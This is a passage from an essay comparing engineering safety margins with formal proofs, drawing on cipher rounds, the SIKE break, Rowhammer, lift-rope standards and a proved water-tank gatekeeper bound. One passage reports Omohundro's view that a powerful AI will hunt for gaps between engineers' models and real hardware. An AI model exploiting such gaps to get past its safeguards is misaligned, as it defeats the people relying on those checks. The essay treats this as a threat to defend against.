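Cryptographers routinely use margins against intelligent opponents. One such margin is the length of the key. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but barely increases the user's work. An attacker with a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

The other margin consists of spare rounds. A cipher scrambles data repeatedly, and each repetition is a round. Salsa20, the encryption program in Lau and colleagues' proof, has 20 rounds. By 2019, the best published attacks worked on versions with about eight, and even those attacks needed an impractical amount of computation. Breaking shortened versions shows how far a cipher is from failure, much as bending a test wing does for an aircraft.

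Some cryptographers think these margins have become too large. Jean-Philippe Aumasson argued in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that ChaCha20, a close relative of Salsa20, would be secure with 8 rounds instead of 20 and would run about two and a half times as fast.

These margins work because they are measured in computation, which is what limits the attacker. An attacker can choose the worst command for the tank but can't choose to guess the right key, and a guess that is wrong in one bit gives no hint that it was close. The tank's margin is measured in metres of water, and an attacker who controls the gauge needs no extra effort to overcome a larger one.

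Even so, a cryptographic margin protects only against the kinds of attack it makes harder. SIKE was a candidate in the US government's competition for encryption that would resist quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The largest version had a much bigger margin against earlier attacks, but it took less than a day to break. A margin also doesn't help if an attacker steals the key, for example through Spectre, because the attacker then doesn't have to break the cipher.

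### Which method fails worse?

Omohundro thinks informal engineering is good enough only against weak opponents. Typical human adversaries rarely exploit the differences between an engineer's model and the real equipment, he argues, but a powerful AI will look for them. His main example is Rowhammer, an electrical effect in which certain patterns of memory access flip bits. He thinks attackers are beating the manufacturers' defences against it. Omohundro would build a formal model of the effect, identify every access pattern that can cause it, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

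The frozen gauge supports the first part of this argument. A margin chosen from experience reflects what has gone wrong so far, but an adversary can try something new. The proposed remedy is less convincing, because the electrical model would have to be right about every memory chip in use, including worn and faulty ones. Giving the gatekeeper static memory avoids the problem more easily. Hansson calls this inherently safe design, meaning that engineers remove a hazard rather than control it, and recommends it as the first step.

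The case against proofs is that a small change can invalidate them. Murray and van Oorschot note that changing one line of code can invalidate a large amount of formal reasoning. If the tank's gauge reads one millimetre low, A2 is false and the original theorem no longer applies, though almost nothing has changed physically. By contrast, a bridge whose steel is 1% weaker than planned still has nearly all of its safety margin.

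Margins also depend on assumptions, which engineers often check less carefully than those of a proof. The European lift standard EN 81-20 calculates the safety factor of the ropes with the loaded car at the lowest landing, which is normally the worst case. *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) describes a lift whose ropes pull at an angle that changes as the car moves. The force on each rope is greater when the car is higher up, so the lift could pass the official calculation and still have less than the required margin. The paper proposes calculating the factor at the worst position instead, as a proof covering every position would have required.

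### Proving the margin

The two methods complement each other. Engineers can write the margin into the specification and then prove that the gatekeeper maintains it. For rounded numbers, Omohundro similarly suggests proving that the range of possible values never overlaps the unsafe region.

For the tank, we set the limit at 9.0 m and keep assumptions A3 and A4 about the pump and the pipes. We replace A2 with the weaker assumption that the gauge reads at most e metres too low and at most one cycle late. We also assume that the level starts at or below 9.2 + e metres.

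*Claim.* The level never exceeds 9.2 + e.

*Proof.* If the gatekeeper blocks a command, the level doesn't rise. If it passes a command u, then m + 0.2u ≤ 9.0. The true level beforehand was at most m + e + 0.2, so afterwards it is at most m + 0.2u + e + 0.2, which is at most 9.2 + e. The same argument applies in every later second. ∎

This theorem is much less brittle than the original because e can be any number. If the gauge reads 0.3 m low, the level stays at or below 9.5 m, and if it reads 0.6 m low, at or below 9.8 m. The floor stays dry for any error up to 0.8 m. Murray and van Oorschot asked how much a proof is worth when an assumption fails. For this assumption, engineers can use the theorem to calculate the answer in metres.

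The proof is also needed where a margin can't help. Half a metre of spare height is useless if the compiled program drops the comparison or another program overwrites the limit. Proofs of machine code can rule out the first fault, and seL4's integrity theorem can rule out the second. The margin then covers uncertainty about the gauge, the pump and the water.

The owner should still keep the old float switch. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has calculated that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation might be wrong and the result would be disastrous. Sweden plans to store its nuclear waste on the same principle, in copper canisters surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock, although the usual risk calculations would not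 require all three barriers.

A proved margin can also help engineers detect a false assumption before the water reaches the rim. If they assume the gauge is accurate to within 0.3 m, the theorem implies that the water will never rise above 9.5 m. A wet mark at 9.6 m, 0.4 m below the rim, would therefore show that at least one assumption is false.
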